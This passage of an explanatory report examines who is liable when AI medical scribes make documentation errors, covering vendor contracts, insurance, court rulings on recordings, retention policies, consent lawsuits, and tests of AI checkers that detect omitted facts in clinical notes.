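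An AI scribe may not legally be a "product". Courts have been reluctant to treat standalone software as one, especially if it provides information or advice, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*. Reed Smith's *AI Enters the Exam Room* reports that AI companies have argued in pending cases that generative AI is a service. It also reports that some courts allow claims over a product's design but not over its expressive content. If a scribe leaves out warfarin that the patient mentioned, the error could fit either description, because the words of a note are content but the omission is also a failure in how the software works.

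The patient would also have to identify a defect, which means explaining how and why the software made the error as well as showing that it did. Most states also require proof that a reasonable, safer design was available. A patient might point to a rival scribe that records medicines more reliably or flags doubtful ones. The test by Anderson and colleagues gives this argument some support, because most of the key facts that some scribes got wrong were right in another product's note. But one omission could be chance, so the patient would probably need evidence from many notes.

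The vendor can argue that the clinician who reviewed the draft is responsible. Mello considers it unsettled whether developers owe a duty to patients when a human makes the final decision. In *Sampson*, the court dismissed an ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because its licensing agreement made physicians responsible for the final decision. The court also found that the developer was not a "healthcare provider" under state law.

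These obstacles don't always protect the vendor. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the plaintiffs claimed that a confusing screen in drug-management software led physicians to think they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. The court upheld the claim. As in the warfarin example, the software misled clinicians about a patient's medication. But the plaintiffs in *Lowe* could point to a specific screen, which is easier to show a jury than the workings of a language model.

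Scribe vendors also lack a defence that some device makers have. Federal law blocks certain injury claims in state courts over devices that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared, but most scribes never go through clearance.

In Medical Economics (2026), a lawyer named Silverboard says a vendor could be liable if its program was "wholly deficient", for example because the developer had trained it on false data. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* describes federal and state proposals for AI product liability, which may change the law.

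### What vendor contracts change

The contract between a vendor and its customer affects who pays. Some vendors' standard terms put nearly all the risk on the customer. ClinicallyAI's *Terms of Service* make the clinician who finalises a note "solely responsible" for its accuracy and completeness. ScribeBerry users agree that the company will not be liable for any loss, damage or expense. In Foley & Lardner's *Aaron Maguregui and Jennifer Hennessy Assess HIPAA Risks of AI Scribes*, two health lawyers report seeing scribe contracts with disclaimers "essentially eliminating liability for the vendor".

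Clinicians may agree to such terms without reading them. Silvertooth (2026), a physician who writes about AI in psychiatric practice, admits in *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* to having routinely clicked "I agree" on software updates.

Even a vendor that accepts some liability may limit the amount. Many software contracts cap it at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI Contracts in Health Care*. Suppose the practice in the warfarin example pays $20,000 a year for its scribe and a jury awards the patient $1 million. Under such a cap, the practice could recover only $20,000 from the vendor, even if the vendor accepted full blame.

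A cap like this limits what the practice can recover from the vendor. It does not normally bind the patient, who did not sign the contract and can still sue the vendor directly. But *Sampson* shows that a contract can also weaken the patient's case if the court uses it to decide who was responsible for the final decision.

A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for better terms, and Mello and Guha wrote in 2024 that hospitals were in a buyer's market, with many developers competing for contracts. The most useful term is probably an indemnity, a promise by the vendor to pay the customer's legal costs and damages in certain cases. Mello and Guha suggest that developers could pay for errors in the AI's output while hospitals pay for errors caused by poor deployment or misuse. Mello also advises customers to make sure the vendor has adequate insurance, since an indemnity from a start-up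 is worth little if the company can't pay. Customers should also make sure disclaimers in the online terms of use don't override the contract.

ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* quotes a clause that is much more favourable to customers. The vendor promises a measured level of accuracy and remains liable for "material errors directly attributable" to its platform. The liability term would matter more in the warfarin example, because a scribe could meet a 98% accuracy target and still leave out the one medicine that injured a patient.

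Many vendors' indemnities cover only intellectual property claims, so they would not cover a claim that a wrong note harmed a patient. Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) advises healthcare organisations to check how liability limits treat patient-safety events.

It isn't clear how common the better terms are. Large hospitals negotiate their own contracts and keep them confidential, as *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* notes. The public terms online mostly show what small practices accept.

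### The position in the UK and Canada

A patient in England would face similar problems suing a vendor. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, explain that software sold without hardware does not appear to count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The patient's easiest route is to show that the clinician was negligent and claim against the employer through vicarious liability. If the claim succeeds, the employer usually pays, but the court has still found the clinician at fault.

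A clinician who loses such a case can ask the software company to contribute to the damages under a 1978 law. But the clinician would have to prove that the company was also liable, and the contract may rule out a contribution. The European Union adopted a directive in 2024 that treats software as a product, but it does not bind the UK.

Half of the 141 scribe users in *Ambient AI in primary care*, the survey of UK general practitioners, were "slightly concerned" about medicolegal risk.

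A clinician can face professional discipline as well as a lawsuit. *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* reports that physicians who sought advice about AI tools worried about "College complaints" as well as negligence claims. In Canada, a College is the provincial body that licenses and disciplines doctors. A regulator can act over poor record-keeping even if nobody was injured.

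### Who should pay

The main argument for holding the clinician liable is that only the clinician both heard the conversation and approved the note. If the draft leaves out warfarin, a family doctor who remembers the patient mentioning it can add it in seconds. The threat of a lawsuit also gives clinicians a reason to keep checking drafts even after months of accurate ones.

This argument depends on the clinician's ability to find the errors. Lawton and colleagues, writing about software that recommends treatments, compare clinicians to the heat sink that draws unwanted heat away from a machine, because clinicians absorb liability for software they did not design and cannot fully understand. A scribe's note is easier to check than a treatment recommendation because the clinician was at the visit. But nobody has measured how many errors clinicians catch, and the clinician usually doesn't choose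 the software or decide how many patients to see in a day.

One argument for holding the hospital liable is that it can give doctors time to review notes, collect reports of errors and switch vendors. McCombs School of Business' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* describes a 2025 brief that urges healthcare organisations to support physicians instead of focusing on individual performance. Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins compares expecting physicians to understand and apply AI alone to expecting pilots to design their own aircraft "while they're flying it".

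Palmieri and colleagues see a weakness in relying on institutions, because thousands of hospitals would each have to test the same products. They contrast this with doctors' qualifications, which state agencies check once so that each hospital doesn't have to, whereas no such agency exists for AI. Gerke, Simon and Roman (2025) likewise point out in *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence* that others must make scribes safe because the Food and Drug Administration doesn't regulate current versions as devices.

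A vendor can fix an error for every customer at once. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue argues that manufacturers and the organisations that deploy AI should pay for all physical injuries its use causes, regardless of fault. The argument depends on three conditions: these businesses can reduce the risk at the lowest cost, consumers have little incentive to avoid risky products, and the remaining injuries are independent enough of one another to insure. Under the scheme, an agency would award fixed benefits, as with workers' compensation, and patients would lose the right to sue in state court over covered injuries.

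In the warfarin example, the patient would no longer have to prove that the scribe was defective or that the doctor's review was careless. Someone would still have to decide whether the scribe's omission or the urgent care doctor's failure to ask about medicines caused the bleeding. Clinicians might also check notes less carefully if someone else always paid. Logue wrote about physical harm from AI in general, including self-driving cars, so a documentation tool several steps removed from the injury might not qualify.

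Sharing liability makes more sense than assigning it all to one party, because each can prevent different errors. Vendors can make omissions rarer, hospitals can spot patterns of errors, and clinicians can catch individual mistakes. The American Medical Association wants the law to shield physicians who use AI products as intended. That could leave some patients with nobody to sue unless the law also made it easier to hold vendors liable.

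### What malpractice insurers say

The malpractice insurer The Doctors Company had no exclusion for AI in October 2025. Srivastava told Medical Economics for *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) that the company would still defend a physician, and potentially pay damages, if AI played a role in a claim. Srivastava knew of no documented US malpractice case in which AI was central, and said most insurers were seeing few AI-specific claims. These statements cover all medical AI, not just scribes. Insurers may also fail to recognise a scribe's error in an ordinary claim about a missed medicine.

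Other insurers have begun to add special terms, known as riders, for practices that rely heavily on AI. According to Srivastava, these often limit coverage to uses that the Food and Drug Administration has approved. Most scribes have no such approval, so a literal reading of the rider might exclude them, even though they seem less risky than many approved devices. Topaz advises organisations to make sure their malpractice policy explicitly covers AI-assisted documentation.

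AI exclusions are still fairly uncommon in Europe, but some insurers pay less or charge higher deductibles when a customer uses an unvalidated tool.

Insurers also advise clinicians on using scribes, and much of the advice is about privacy. ProAssurance's *Always On* recommends documenting patients' consent and setting rules for keeping or destroying the audio. The Doctors Company's *AI Scribe Risk Mitigation Checklist for Practices and Clinicians* cites recent class actions over consent.

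### Better notes and the choice not to use a scribe

A scribe could also help a doctor defend against a claim. Suppose the family doctor had warned the patient that some antibiotics are dangerous with warfarin. A doctor writing the note from memory might leave the warning out, and the patient could later deny having heard it. In HMP Global Learning Network's *How AI Is Reshaping Clinical Practice, Governance, and Patient Trust*, a physician named Blakely credits the scribe DeepScribe with capturing medication counselling that might otherwise be missing from the notes.

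That benefit depends on the note being right, and AI scribes sometimes record advice that nobody gave. Such an entry could protect a doctor who never warned the patient. But if the patient proved it false, it could cast doubt on the rest of the note.

If scribes turn out to make care safer, a doctor who refuses to use one could in theory be negligent. Srivastava has said that not using AI "could be seen as negligent", but that relying on it too heavily may be careless. Simon explains that under the custom standard, a doctor who doesn't use a technology is not in breach until enough of the specialty has adopted it, and expects AI to change the standard of care gradually, in some subspecialties before others.

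Courts still seem far from finding doctors negligent for writing careful notes by hand instead of using an AI scribe. Many physicians don't have a scribe, and those who do often write notes without it. The newer standard of care relies less on custom, so a court could expect doctors to use a safer tool before most of them had adopted it. But the patient would need evidence that the tool was safer, and no study has shown that signed notes contain fewer harmful errors when a scribe drafts them. The patient would also have to prove that a scribe would have recorded the missing fact.

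## Recordings, drafts and logs as evidence in court

If the patient in the warfarin example sues, the family doctor may reply that the patient never mentioned the drug. In the past, the written note was generally the only record of what people said during a visit, according to Hippo Education's *Medical Malpractice and AI Scribing Apps*. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026) lists audio, transcripts, summaries, draft notes and system logs as records that an AI scribe can now produce from a single visit. The electronic health record usually adds a history of edits and the times when the note was opened and signed.

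Any of these could help either side in the warfarin case:

| Record | How it could help the patient | How it could help the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | The patient mentions warfarin | The doctor asks about medicines, and the patient leaves warfarin out |
| Transcript | It contains the word "warfarin", which the note omits | It doesn't contain the word, which supports the doctor if no audio survives |
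| Draft note | It lacks warfarin, so the doctor had a mistake to catch | It shows that the omission began with the software |
| Edit history | The doctor changed nothing | The doctor corrected other mistakes, which suggests a real review |
| Signing log | The doctor signed eight seconds after opening the draft | The doctor had the draft open for four minutes |

Comparing the records can also show where the mistake entered. If the patient says "warfarin" in the audio but the word isn't in the transcript, speech recognition missed it. If the transcript has the word but the draft doesn't, the language model left it out. If the draft lists warfarin and the signed note doesn't, somebody deleted it during review, and the doctor can no longer blame the software. A patient who sues the vendor would need this kind of comparison to identify a defect. If the system keeps confidence scores, they might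 also show that the software rated a drug name as doubtful but presented it as certain.

The signing log may not show how carefully the doctor checked the note. At 250 words a minute, a 400-word note takes about a minute and a half to read, so nobody could read it properly in eight seconds. But the doctor may have checked the draft in the scribe's own app before moving it into the record. Four minutes is also ambiguous, since the doctor could have spent three of them on the phone.

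A hasty signature looks worse if the clinician also attested to a careful review. UTHealth Houston's *Introducing*, a compliance page on AI scribes, suggests that clinicians attest to having "reviewed and verified that this documentation accurately reflects the encounter". A patient's lawyer could show the jury that sentence and then the eight seconds the clinician took to sign. The patient would still have to prove that a careful review would have caught the omission and prevented the injury.

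### The Washington State ruling

In March 2026, Gail Renee Raphael had a telehealth visit with a physician at The Vancouver Clinic in Washington State. Henry recounts in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* that they discussed the physician's failed attempts to find a rheumatologist who would treat Raphael. At the end of the visit, the physician withdrew as Raphael's doctor. The clinic's DAX scribe had recorded the conversation, and Raphael asked the Clark County Superior Court to order the clinic to provide the recording.

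The case, *Raphael v. Mantei*, depended on a state medical records law. Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 70.02 RCW* (2023) gives patients the right to examine and copy their recorded health care information. A provider can refuse if it compiled the information and uses it "solely for litigation, quality assurance, peer review, or administrative purposes".

On 7 August 2026 the court ruled that the recording fell under this exception. It took "administrative purpose" to mean "for the internal operation or use of an institution". Physicians used the recording to help prepare a written record. The court considered this an internal use, so the clinic did not have to hand over the recording.

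The American Medical Association and two Washington associations, representing physicians and hospitals, had filed a brief supporting this result. They compared the recording to dictation or handwritten notes, which help a physician write the chart but aren't part of it. They argued that only the final note reflects the physician's professional judgment and guides the patient's care.

The comparison is imperfect because a doctor's handwritten notes contain what the doctor thought worth writing down, whereas a recording also contains what the doctor missed. The recording is therefore less a product of professional judgment, as the associations argued, but better evidence of what the patient said. The word "solely" also leaves room for another reading, because the clinic made the recording to produce a note that other clinicians would use for treatment.

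The decision is a trial court ruling, so it does not bind other courts, though other judges may find its reasoning persuasive. It also interprets one state's statute, and other states word theirs differently. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* suggests that the dispute could be a sign of more litigation. As of early December 2026, it appears that no appeal has been reported.

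### Asking for records and suing for them

Raphael relied on a patient's right of access, which applies whether or not the patient is suing anybody. HIPAA, the federal privacy law, provides a similar right. It covers the "designated record set", which McDermott's *All About AI Scribes* defines as the medical record, the billing record and any other record used to make decisions about the patient. The right lasts only while the provider keeps the information in that set, according to the regulation's text in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*.

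It is less clear whether a scribe's recording belongs to the set. UCSF Health tells patients that it does not, calls the recording "a temporary aid" and refuses to provide copies. But McDermott's lawyers think a recording or transcript could qualify, depending on how clinicians use it. For example, if a doctor puts off finishing the note and relies on the recording in the meantime, the recording could become part of the set by default. They advise organisations to clarify when a scribe's output belongs to the set.

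Signing logs cause similar confusion. Hall Render's *Health Care Privacy Law Takeaways for a Compliant 2026* (2026) describes recurring misunderstandings in 2025 about what patients can request when they want audit logs. HIPAA entitles patients to an accounting of certain disclosures, which would show who received their information but not how long the doctor had the note open.

If a patient sues, a court can order the clinic to produce material that isn't part of the medical record. This happens in discovery, the stage when each side must give the other relevant evidence. The malpractice insurer ProAssurance warns physicians that a complete recording, if the system keeps one, "will undoubtedly be discoverable in litigation". It adds that even a seemingly minor inconsistency between the audio and the note could hurt the physician.

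The American Medical Association wants courts to protect recordings from discovery as well, but the reasoning in *Raphael* doesn't extend to discovery. The exception for administrative purposes appears in the Washington statute's section on patients' own requests. A separate section on discovery requires a lawyer to give the provider and the patient at least 14 days' notice, after which the provider must disclose the information unless a court forbids it. That section doesn't repeat the exception, but it requires disclosure "in accordance with this chapter", a phrase a clinic could cite to argue for withholding the recording.

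A right of access to the recording matters most before a lawsuit begins. Before paying a lawyer, a patient could listen to the recording and find out whether they had mentioned warfarin. Without that right, they might have to sue to hear it, and by then the recording may no longer exist.

### How long recordings last

According to IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient support group's summary of an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, most US healthcare institutions delete the transcript after the clinician finalises the note. Many never receive the audio from the vendor at all. Retention periods vary widely:

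- The vendor CarePilot either doesn't store audio or deletes it within 24 hours, and cannot recover it afterwards.
- UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days, as Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* reports.
- Insight Health's *Data Retention in Aura AI Scribe* gives a limit of 21 days for notes and transcripts on the free plan, and 30, 60 or 90 days on paid plans.
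- Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot* gives a limit of 90 days for audio and transcripts, but 180 days for voice dictation.
- Athelas' *Scribe Retention Policy* explains that the company deletes nothing until the customer sets a limit.

Clinicians may not know what recordings their vendor still holds. Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs* says nurses can't play back a recording because the company doesn't retain audio after processing it, but it also gives a retention period of up to 90 days for audio. A hospital would need a clear answer from the vendor before telling a court that no recording exists.

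The main reason for deleting transcripts is fear of malpractice suits, according to IPCSG's summary. Insight Health argues that duplicate copies of patient information add risk without adding value, since the health record is the legal record. Foley & Lardner's lawyers also point to the cost of storing recordings and reviewing them in a lawsuit, and to the side comments and half-finished thoughts that recordings capture and nobody meant to preserve.

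In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, Flynn similarly warns that keeping too much material creates legal risk of its own. Shah recommends putting reviewed content in the medical record, applying a retention policy to drafts, and storing logs and confidence scores separately. This arrangement may keep the chart tidy, but a court could still order the organisation to produce the logs.

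Keeping the audio can protect a careful doctor. If the doctor warned the patient about taking antibiotics with warfarin, a recording of the warning is far stronger evidence than a sentence in an AI-drafted note, because scribes sometimes add advice that nobody gave. McDermott's lawyers list quality control, training and proof of a patient's aggressive behaviour as other reasons to keep recordings. A practice may also need the audio to recover money from its vendor, because a contract that makes the vendor liable for errors "directly attributable" to its platform is hard to enforce if the practice can't show what the patient said.

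Deleting the audio doesn't remove all the evidence against a doctor, either. Majid Afshar, who led the 24-week scribe trial, told the Oman Observer that the draft and the doctor's edits stay in the electronic record after the audio and transcript are gone. Products differ, but where this is true, a patient's lawyer could still show that the doctor signed an unedited draft. The doctor would no longer have the recording, which might have shown that the patient never mentioned warfarin.

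Nobody appears to have measured whether recordings would help patients or clinicians more often in malpractice suits. Privacy is a stronger reason than malpractice risk to delete recordings quickly, because a deleted recording can't leak, while a recording's effect on a lawsuit depends on what people said.

### When deletion has to stop

A clinic can generally delete recordings under a routine policy until it reasonably expects a claim. After that, it must preserve relevant evidence, even if it would normally delete it. A litigation hold is the instruction to stop deleting. Destroying evidence in breach of this duty is spoliation, and courts can punish it. In federal court, a judge can tell the jury to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to deprive the other side of it. State courts, which hear most malpractice cases, have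 their own rules.

In the warfarin example, the urgent care doctor prescribed the antibiotic two weeks after the family doctor's visit. Under a 14-day policy, the audio would be deleted at about the time the patient collected the prescription, before any injury and before the clinic had a reason to save it. Under a 90-day policy, the patient would have about 11 weeks from the prescription to recover, suspect the note and contact the clinic. Patients commonly have a year or more to file a malpractice suit, so many could sue in time and find the audio already deleted.

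A letter saying that the patient is considering a claim would normally trigger the duty to preserve evidence. In Washington, a request for records might also help, because state law requires providers to keep existing health care information while the request is pending. It isn't clear whether that protects a recording that the provider can refuse to release. Patients there can also ask the provider to correct the note. If the provider refuses, it must let the patient add a statement of disagreement, which at least puts the patient's account on file while memories are fresh.

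A litigation hold has to cover the vendor too, since the vendor often stores the audio. Foley & Lardner's lawyers advise healthcare organisations to make sure the deletion terms in their contracts allow for these holds. Athelas warns its customers that turning off automatic deletion won't restore data the system has already removed.

### The consent and privacy suits

The public lawsuits over recordings are not malpractice cases. As reported, no plaintiff in them claims that a wrong note led to careless treatment and a physical injury.

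Plaintiffs sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court on 8 April 2026, alleging that the organisations recorded patients without meaningful consent, according to TechTarget. The complaint alleges that patients had no "clear notice" that they were being recorded or that the recordings were sent to outside systems (Ars Technica, *Californians sue over AI tool that records doctor visits*, 2026). Dayton Children's Hospital told Van Alstin that it strongly disputes the allegations in the suit against it. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a similar suit under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law.

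Such claims are easier to bring for many patients at once because they concern the recording itself, so nobody has to trace an injury to a particular note. The Sharp HealthCare suit, for example, is a proposed class action on behalf of Sharp patients (Sisson, *Does AI belong in the exam room?*). By the suit's estimate, Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*).

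The Sharp complaint contains one allegation about accuracy. Plaintiff Jose Saucedo alleges that Abridge automatically inserted into charts statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", according to de Marco. He says neither happened and wants the records corrected. According to the complaint, the clinic apologised and acknowledged the recording. Sharp declined to comment on the case, and no court appears to have ruled on the allegation.

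If Saucedo is right, the note describes a conversation that never happened, much as some scribes in the audit by Fox and colleagues recorded examinations that weren't done. The cause may be different, because a sentence that appears automatically in every note is more likely to come from a fixed template than from a language model filling a gap. A template could put the same false statement in thousands of charts. In a malpractice case, a patient's lawyer could use a false consent statement to argue that the doctor hadn't read the rest of the note either.

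The audio could show whether anyone asked Saucedo for permission, if the recording had started by then. But the clinic allegedly told Saucedo that the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month before deletion. The appointment was in July and Saucedo sued in late November, so unless someone preserved the file, the best evidence about the consent statement may have been deleted before the suit.

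## Ways to prevent and catch the mistakes

The experts who spoke to Healthcare Dive recommend pilots, timely review, staff training, prompts to confirm medicines, and audits that continue after launch. These precautions are sensible, but the article cites no evidence that any of them reduces errors in signed notes. The safeguard with the most detailed test results is a second AI system that compares the draft with the transcript. When it is set to keep false alarms at a tolerable rate, it still misses most omissions.

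### Pilots

A hospital can run a pilot to learn which errors a scribe often makes in its own clinics. In a pilot at Davis, Taylor and colleagues kept the survey to four questions so that physicians would complete it, and physicians took a median of 38 seconds to enter their answers. Despite repeated reminders, most of them checked fewer drafts than the team had asked for. The team measured errors in the drafts, but not whether the pilot led to better notes.

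Small pilots can't reliably rule out rare errors. If 1% of drafts contain a serious error, a hospital that checks 100 drafts has a 37% chance of finding no serious errors (0.99^100). If it checks 356, as Davis did, the chance falls to about 3%.

A pilot in a quiet clinic where everyone speaks the same language won't show how well the scribe works with noise, interpreters or telephone calls. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells hospitals to confirm that a product works for people with different accents. It also limits pilots to four months, so that a hospital can't avoid the normal safety requirements by calling long-term use a pilot.

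### Prompt review and a short checklist

Reviewing notes promptly should help most with omissions, because clinicians can catch those only from memory. Experts cited by Healthcare Dive want hospitals to set deadlines for review, but the benefit of a deadline is unknown.

A clinician with little time could also concentrate on the entries most likely to be dangerously wrong. The audit by Fox and colleagues suggests five:

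| Check | Question for the clinician | Errors it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies and doses | Which medicines, doses and allergies did we discuss, and does the note match? | Missing medicines, wrong doses, invented allergies |
| Examinations | Did I examine everything listed here? | Findings from examinations that never happened |
| Identity | Are the patient's name and sex right? | Invented or mixed-up personal details |
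| Diagnosis | Does the note give my conclusion, and is it as certain as I was? | Missing diagnoses, possible diagnoses recorded as confirmed |
| Plans | Has everything recorded as done actually happened? | Tests, referrals and treatments that were only proposed |

These categories cover up to 345 of the audit's 618 findings, or 56%. The checklist would miss others, such as cases where the scribe made a warning less urgent or left out advice about work.

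The first question probably works best if the clinician answers it before reading the draft, because its list may be incomplete and could influence what they remember. Nobody appears to have tested a checklist like this with clinicians.

### Training with planted errors

Raka and colleagues propose teaching trainees to review AI-drafted notes as a separate skill. A trainee would take part in a simulated visit with an AI scribe running, then correct a draft in which instructors had planted omissions, inaccuracies and fabrications. The first exercises would use one type of error, and later ones would use subtler errors. Because the instructors know which errors they planted, they can calculate what share of each type the trainee catches, which is very hard to do in a real clinic.

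Trainees would also rate their confidence in each review and compare it with their score, which could help correct overconfidence. In other exercises, they would decide when to override the scribe or would write notes without one.

Raka and colleagues say their framework still needs testing. In May 2026, they looked at public information from 25 well-funded US medical schools and found no curriculum that explicitly covered AI scribes. Even a successful trial in a simulation centre would leave some doubt, because trainees who expect planted errors may read more carefully than a doctor finishing notes at the end of the day. Planting errors in real patients' drafts would be more realistic, but a missed error could harm a patient.

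### Audits after launch

Audits are meant to catch problems that appear after the pilot, such as a vendor update that makes the notes worse. NHS England advises hospitals to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Its letter to hospital leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), adds that contracts should give hospitals the right to audit the product and deal with problems, including when the vendor updates the AI model. This would help hospitals that can't tell when an update has happened.

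Ekstrom suggests that hospitals audit each step in order, measuring transcription errors for each language, accent and dialect, then errors in who said what, and finally omissions from the note. If one group's notes were worse, the results would show where the problem began. Ekstrom considers this feasible with existing tools but doesn't report a trial of it.

An audit of this kind needs recordings, which many hospitals and vendors delete quickly. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (July 2026), a report by the US Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), notes that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts, which limits independent checks of their accuracy. A hospital could compromise by keeping a small sample of recordings for audit, with the patients' consent, and deleting the rest.

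Audits also take clinicians' time. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that even their short survey might be impractical for long-term monitoring because a person has to review every note. They are studying whether figures that vendors collect automatically, such as the share of words edited, track physicians' ratings. If so, a hospital could use those figures to decide which notes a person should check.

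### Patients who read their notes

Patients can check details that nobody else can, such as whether they said they had stopped a medicine. They are well placed to catch invented histories, wrong medicines and missing symptoms, but are less likely to notice a misreported test result.

Good Morning America describes a doctor in Pennsylvania who showed a patient the AI scribe's summary at the end of a visit. The patient could also read the note later on the patient portal. Showing the summary during the visit is quick and lets the patient object while both people still remember the conversation.

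Urban may be right that the scribe "made sure we didn't miss anything", but patients may also be too impressed by a polished note to look for gaps. Asking patients "Which medicines are you taking?" would test the note better than asking "Does this look right?" Several patients have found serious errors in their records, but no study seems to have measured how many errors patients catch when a doctor shows them the draft.

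### Safeguards in the product

Some scribes link each statement in the note to the part of the transcript that supports it. These links mainly help catch fabrications. A clinician who doubts an aspirin allergy in the note can click on it and see whether the patient mentioned one, without replaying the recording.

Links can't reveal an omission, because a sentence missing from the note has no link to click. They can also make an error look well supported. In the visit with the retracted splint, a link from "Thumb spica applied" might show the clinician's proposal but not the retraction just after it. If speech recognition misheard a drug name, the link would lead to the same wrong name in the transcript and wouldn't expose the error unless the product also plays the audio.

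Flags on uncertain passages are meant to catch misheard words. For example, a product could highlight a drug name that the speech recognition software rated as doubtful. Flags should work less well for fabrications by the language model, which can give a high probability to an ordinary phrase that nobody said. Too many flags would also lead clinicians to ignore them.

Healthcare Dive's experts recommend using the electronic health record's prompts to confirm medicines, doses and allergies. These prompts can catch a wrong dose if the existing medication list is correct. They would not catch the missing warfarin in the earlier example, because it wasn't on the list, but a prompt for the clinician to name any new medicines might.

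NHS England also tells hospitals to buy scribes that connect to the health record, which reduces invented identities and notes pasted into the wrong chart.

Adding links or flags to drafts could plausibly reduce the number of errors in signed notes, but the effect is unknown. A trial could plant errors in drafts, give some clinicians versions with links or flags and others plain versions, then compare how many of the errors each group caught.

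### AI that checks the draft

An AI checker looks for differences between the transcript and the draft. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, published in August 2026 by the team behind the audit of three scribes, tests how well this works. The team has a commercial interest, but it reported that its own checker, which it uses in production, was among those that did badly.

The researchers needed notes with known errors, but they couldn't treat doctors' notes as correct because all 98 they compared with transcripts contained at least one material discrepancy. They therefore corrected notes against the transcripts and made faulty copies, each with a single error. The main test used 293 notes with a fact removed, 202 with a statement added or altered, and 112 corrected notes without an inserted error.

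They tried eight basic checker designs. Some looked only for unsupported statements, while others also looked for missing information. Some answered yes or no, and others gave a score. The team ran each checker either once or eight times. The scores mentioned earlier (0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions) are how often a checker rated the faulty note below its correct original, with ties counted as half.

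Even those results overstate how well the checkers would work in a hospital, which has no correct original to compare with the draft. The design that did best on omissions flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the complete ones, so a flag was very weak evidence of an omission. Another design flagged 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete notes.

The instructions for the team's production checker included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not help. Instructing the checker to report omissions raised its catch rate to only 25.6%, and the checker also flagged 12.1% of complete notes.

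### Listing the facts first

The researchers got better results by replacing the question "is anything missing?" with a series of specific ones. Their main method has four steps:

1. An AI model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the medically important facts. There were about 39 per visit.
2. A second step removes duplicates and facts that the transcript doesn't support. It grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
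3. The checker looks for each remaining fact in the note and records whether it is fully present, partly present or absent. It then takes a second look at any fact marked absent.
4. If a critical fact is absent, the system flags the note and names the fact.

Suppose the patient mentions an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin and the scribe leaves it out of the note. Step 1 puts the allergy on the list. In step 3, the question is whether the note records that allergy, which is much easier to answer than whether the note is complete.

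The rule in step 4 matters because an average would hide the missing allergy. On average, complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. In a smaller test, the rule caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions, while a cutoff based on the average caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

The second method puts the whole procedure into a single prompt. Software that rewrites prompts and keeps the better versions produced an instruction to list the facts first and then check each one. When it could reason at enough length, the model usually scored complete notes 10 out of 10. The researchers ran the prompt three times on each note and flagged the note if at least two scores were below 10.

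| | Four-step method | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 72 of 293 (24.6%) | 108 of 293 (36.9%) |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 60 of 151 (39.7%) | 89 of 151 (58.9%) |
| Complete notes that it wrongly flagged | 3 of 112 (2.7%) | 7 of 112 (6.2%) |
| What the clinician receives | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation from the transcript | A score |
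| Cost per note, as the paper reports it | $0.45 | $0.046 |

The single prompt catches more omissions for less money, but it only flags the note for the clinician to reread, while the four-step method shows the clinician what to look for.

Suppose that 154 of 1,000 notes have an omission, the share in the audit of three scribes. At these rates, the four-step method would correctly flag about 38 of them, miss the other 116, and wrongly flag about 23 complete notes. The single prompt would correctly flag 57, miss 97, and wrongly flag 52. An unflagged note could therefore still have something missing, and a clinician who treated the lack of a flag as approval might catch fewer errors than before.

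### How the checkers did on real scribes' notes

The researchers also ran both methods on 261 notes from the commercial scribes in their audit. The panel had found an omission in 87 of these and no error in the other 174.

The four-step method flagged 51.7% of the notes with omissions and 22.4% of the others. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with omissions and 44.2% of the others. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably real omissions that the strict panel had rejected, so the true false-alarm rates may be lower. Even so, a hospital can't assume that using the published settings will reproduce the published results.

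After the researchers reset the single prompt's cutoff for these notes, it caught 32.2% of the omissions with 5.2% false alarms. They did not readjust the four-step method, but its flags were often specific enough to be useful. In 34 of the 45 notes with omissions that it flagged, it named the same missing fact as the panel, according to an automatic comparison of the wording.

Both methods have trouble when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. The four-step method caught none of 57 such cases, and the single prompt caught four. These omissions are less serious because the information is still in the note, but a doctor who looks only at the allergy list won't see an allergy mentioned under the patient's history.

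The four-step method is also worse than the basic designs at detecting added or altered statements. It scored 0.66 on these errors, while the single prompt scored 0.98, probably because an invented diagnosis doesn't remove any fact from the list. A hospital using the four-step method would need a second checker for fabrications.

Both methods rely on the transcript being accurate. If speech recognition drops the word "warfarin", the fact never gets onto the list, and neither method can detect the omission. The checkers also worked only with English-language visits and could not examine medication lists or other structured fields in the health record.

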